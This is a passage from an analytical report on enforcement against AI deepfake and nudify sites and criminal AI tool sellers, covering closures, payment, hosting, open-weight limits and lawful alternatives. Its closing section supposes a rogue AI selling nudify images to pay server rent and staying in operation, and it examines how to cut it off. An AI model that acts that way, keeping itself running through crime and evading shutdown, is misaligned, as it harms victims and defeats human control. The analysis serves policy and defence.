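The 4chan section normally had about 10,000 posts a week, so its increase was large. The researchers read 1,000 opening posts there and found that 86% asked for a sexual deepfake. On the second unnamed site, the sections for fakes and celebrities showed no clear change.

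These results are good evidence that activity on the three sites did not fall, but weaker evidence that the closure caused the increase. On the first unnamed site, growth began in March, before the vote. 4chan was offline for much of April, which disrupted the comparison. AI tools also improved during 2025, which could have helped the deepfake sections grow faster than the ordinary pornography sections even if MrDeepFakes had stayed open.

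MrDeepFakes had fewer than 2,000 uploaders, so they probably can't account for all of the growth. The first unnamed site gained about 2,550 extra newly active contributors over the 23 weeks, though the researchers could count the same person again after a two-month absence. Some of the other contributors may have been MrDeepFakes visitors who had never uploaded there. The study did not cover Telegram, where many members had already regrouped, according to a 404 Media report cited by the blog aboutdeepfakes (2025).

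The study counted people who posted, but most of MrDeepFakes' audience only watched. Some of those viewers may have stopped looking when the site's free library disappeared. The data also end in September 2025, eight months before the 48-hour rule took effect, so they can't show whether the rule works.

Something similar happened in 2018, when two large sites for sex advertisements stopped operating soon after the US Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research that found, within months, significantly more advertisements, and more visitors to sites outside American jurisdiction. MrDeepFakes itself opened in 2018, about a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake community.

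Closures do more damage when customers can't easily get the same thing elsewhere. For example, three criminal chatbots stopped working when OpenAI retired two models in 2024. A new seller could choose another model, but the three chatbots' customers lost what they had paid for.

### Payment firms, app stores and hosts

Payment companies can cut a seller's income without knowing who the seller is. Civitai lost card payments in May 2025 and turned to cryptocurrency. It had changed its content rules the month before, so the pressure on such sites may have affected what they allow as well as how they collect money. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro see the move to cryptocurrency as a sign that sellers can get around payment bans. But they don't show how many of Civitai's customers switched too, and someone who wants to spend a few dollars may not bother to buy cryptocurrency first.

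Leaving a seller with an ordinary payment company can also help the police identify customers. In October 2026 the FBI moved to seize two sites accused of selling real intimate images that hackers had stolen. RadarOnline's *FBI Moves to Seize 'Nude Leaks' Sites* (2026), a tabloid report based on court documents, says that records from the payment service Coinbase Commerce identified 163 American customers. The site kept selling after it stopped using Coinbase. In July 2025 an administrator claimed it earned $25,000 to $30,000 a month. The case involved no AI, but nudify customers leave the same kinds of records when they pay through a company that checks their identity.

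App stores have more control, because most phone users install apps only through them. Before it closed, MrDeepFakes prominently featured an app called Deepswap, whose website linked to versions in Apple's and Google's stores. The Google version had more than 10,000 downloads before it left the store in January 2025, according to Bellingcat's *Faking It* (2025).

The published totals can't show whether removals have reduced use. The Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) reports 483 million downloads and more than $122 million in revenue by April 2026, but the Tech Transparency Project had already counted far more downloads in January. Cumulative downloads can't fall, so the two counts must cover different apps.

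Removing nudify websites from search engines could prevent many more visits than banning their advertisements. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, the busiest sites get about a quarter of their visits from unpaid search results and very few from display advertising. Some customers would still find the sites in other ways. But many who now go straight to a site may first have found it through a search, so removal could eventually reduce visits by more than a quarter.

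Hosting companies can shut a site down completely, as the end of MrDeepFakes shows. The British Act gives them a strong reason to act on complaints, because a host loses its exemption if it learns that it stores a nudify tool and doesn't remove it promptly. Operators can prepare for this by spreading a site across several companies. One unnamed site in Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's study used several web addresses, domain registrars and network providers, and apparently ignored removal requests.

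Sellers of criminal AI tools use a similar defence. Their channels back each other up, Halcyon's Cynthia Kaiser explained, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine. If a website closes, the Telegram bot still sells the product. If Telegram bans the channel, a forum advertisement remains, and if police seize the forum, customers can go back to the website. A free version can keep circulating after the paid one stops. The bots take orders, send notices and answer customers without staff, so opening another shop takes little work.

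Suppose a seller has four channels and each attempt to close one has an 80% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, all four succeed only 41% of the time. But if all four channels use the same payment account, an attempt to close that account has an 80% chance of interrupting every sale. A seller that depends on one model supplier or one wallet therefore has fewer backups than it has shops, which is why Kaiser's call for model providers, payment firms and hosts to work together makes sense.

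### Limits on open-weight models

Before releasing a model, a developer can filter its training data, removing certain pictures or documents so that the model learns less about how to produce the unwanted material. This can last longer than training a model to refuse, because someone who removes the refusals still can't get knowledge that the model never learned. They have to train it on the missing material, which is fairly easy for a style of image and much harder for specialist knowledge that few people have collected.

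Filtering training data is not enough on its own to control what image models produce. When Stability AI removed much of the sexual material from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 in 2022, many users stayed with the earlier version. People can also make add-ons that teach a model what its developer left out. Filtering for child sexual abuse material is even harder because an image model can combine things it learned separately. A model trained on innocent pictures of children and legal adult pornography may be able to produce abuse material without having seen any.

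Developers can't recall downloaded copies, so rules for new models have the least effect where old models are good enough, as they are for making many fake nudes. The rules could do more to limit hacking, because old attack methods lose value as companies fix weaknesses, and an attacker who can't get newer open-weight models falls further behind. The benefit depends on most leading developers following the rules, since one capable unfiltered release would be enough for many users.

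The EU rules accommodate open-weight releases. They list data cleaning among the possible safeguards, and a developer's duties after misuse depend partly on how it released the model. If users need to do significant technical work to turn a model into a nudify tool, the original developer may not be responsible for that. The ban much more clearly covers someone who adapts the model for this purpose and distributes the result. The British offence also covers people who adapt tools.

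Model-sharing sites can make those adapted versions harder to find. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, cites Oxford research showing that most deepfake tools are on reputable platforms that fail to enforce their own rules. Those platforms could therefore do more without a new law. But if a site removes a file only after a complaint, people have time to copy it. The code for DeepFaceLab, a widely used face-swapping program, was still free to copy after its developers stopped updating it.

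Hosting rules probably affect beginners most. An experienced user may already have the file or know someone who does, while a teenager searching for a nudify tool may give up or choose something else when the first results disappear. Comparing download counts across several model-sharing sites before and after a removal would test this.

### Could lawful services take the customers?

Tiered access could take honest professionals out of the grey market. A penetration tester with approved access doesn't have to trust a reseller or settle for a weaker local model. OpenAI's tests show that a specialised model can do work its general models refuse, so it is good enough for these professionals to use, but not how many approved users had previously gone to unofficial sellers. Freelancers who can't get the highest level of approval would still have a reason to use resellers or local models.

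Vetting would do little to keep customers who leave for other reasons. Poison Claude's main attraction is its discount, and many buyers from Chinese relays can't get an official account. Providers would be more likely to win these customers back by lowering prices or selling in more countries, though they may have legal or commercial reasons not to do either. Approved accounts would also become valuable to thieves, because they could be used to get answers that ordinary accounts can't.

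The case for allowing legal adult content is stronger. In Permiso's experiment, a service used a stolen key mostly for sexual role-play, much of it harmless. Lawful providers could serve those customers without the owners of stolen keys paying the bill, and could still refuse role-play about children. Sex advertisements moved to offshore sites after 2018, which also suggests that closing regulated services can leave customers with less regulated ones. The comparison is imperfect because chatbot users and people who buy sex want different things.

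People who oppose this worry that ordinary services would make sexual AI seem normal, and that some users would move on from fictional adults to real people. The EU regulation warns similarly that systems which generate child sexual abuse material risk normalising sexual violence against children. But it gives no measurement of that effect, and lawful sexual fiction about adults is a very different product.

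The Grok scandal is the best evidence that easy access can create new use, though publicity may have caused much of the surge in requests. Grok was altering images of real people without their consent, so the scandal supports strict limits on images of real people more than a ban on erotic fiction.

Legal adult services also can't supply a fake of a particular woman who would never agree to it. Under the EU rules, a company whose system is meant to make intimate images of real people needs a reliable way to collect and prove their consent. A performer could use such a system to make pictures of herself, but a man who wants pictures of his colleague wouldn't have her consent.

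Legal erotic chat would probably take some business from stolen accounts and uncensored role-play apps, but have little effect on deepfakes. A provider that lifted its ban on erotic chat in only some countries could test this by comparing traffic to those apps across countries. Researchers would also need to ask users whether they had begun making images of real people, because traffic to role-play apps could fall while use of deepfake apps rose.

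### Which measures would bind a rogue AI?

Criminal penalties would do little to deter a rogue AI. The British offence applies to a "person", and software with no legal identity cannot be imprisoned or fined. A developer who built an agent to sell nudify pictures could still face prosecution after abandoning it. Prosecution would be much harder if the developer had released a general agent that later began selling the pictures on its own.

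Payment firms, app stores and hosts can cut off any account that breaks their rules, without having to prove that the seller is an AI. Selling through several channels would protect a rogue AI's shop just as it protects a human seller's, but it wouldn't protect the AI's server.

A fairly small loss of sales could matter more to a rogue AI than to a human seller. A chatbot with 600 subscribers at $35 a month brings in $21,000, enough for the $17,520 rent on the eight-card server that can run GLM-5.3. If actions by search engines and hosts together reduce its subscribers by a quarter, revenue falls to $15,750, which is less than the rent. A human seller could close the server and start again later, but the AI would need savings, a cheaper model or another source of income to keep running.

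Limits on new open-weight releases wouldn't disable a copy the AI already had. They could keep the AI from moving to a better model, and would also stop human competitors from downloading one. Lawful services would threaten its income more directly, because they could take customers who wanted legal erotic chat or help with security work and leave the AI with those who wanted help with crime.

If the AI used a human partner to rent servers or collect card payments, the partner could go to prison under the same laws as any other seller. Police who found him might then trace the server and shut it down.
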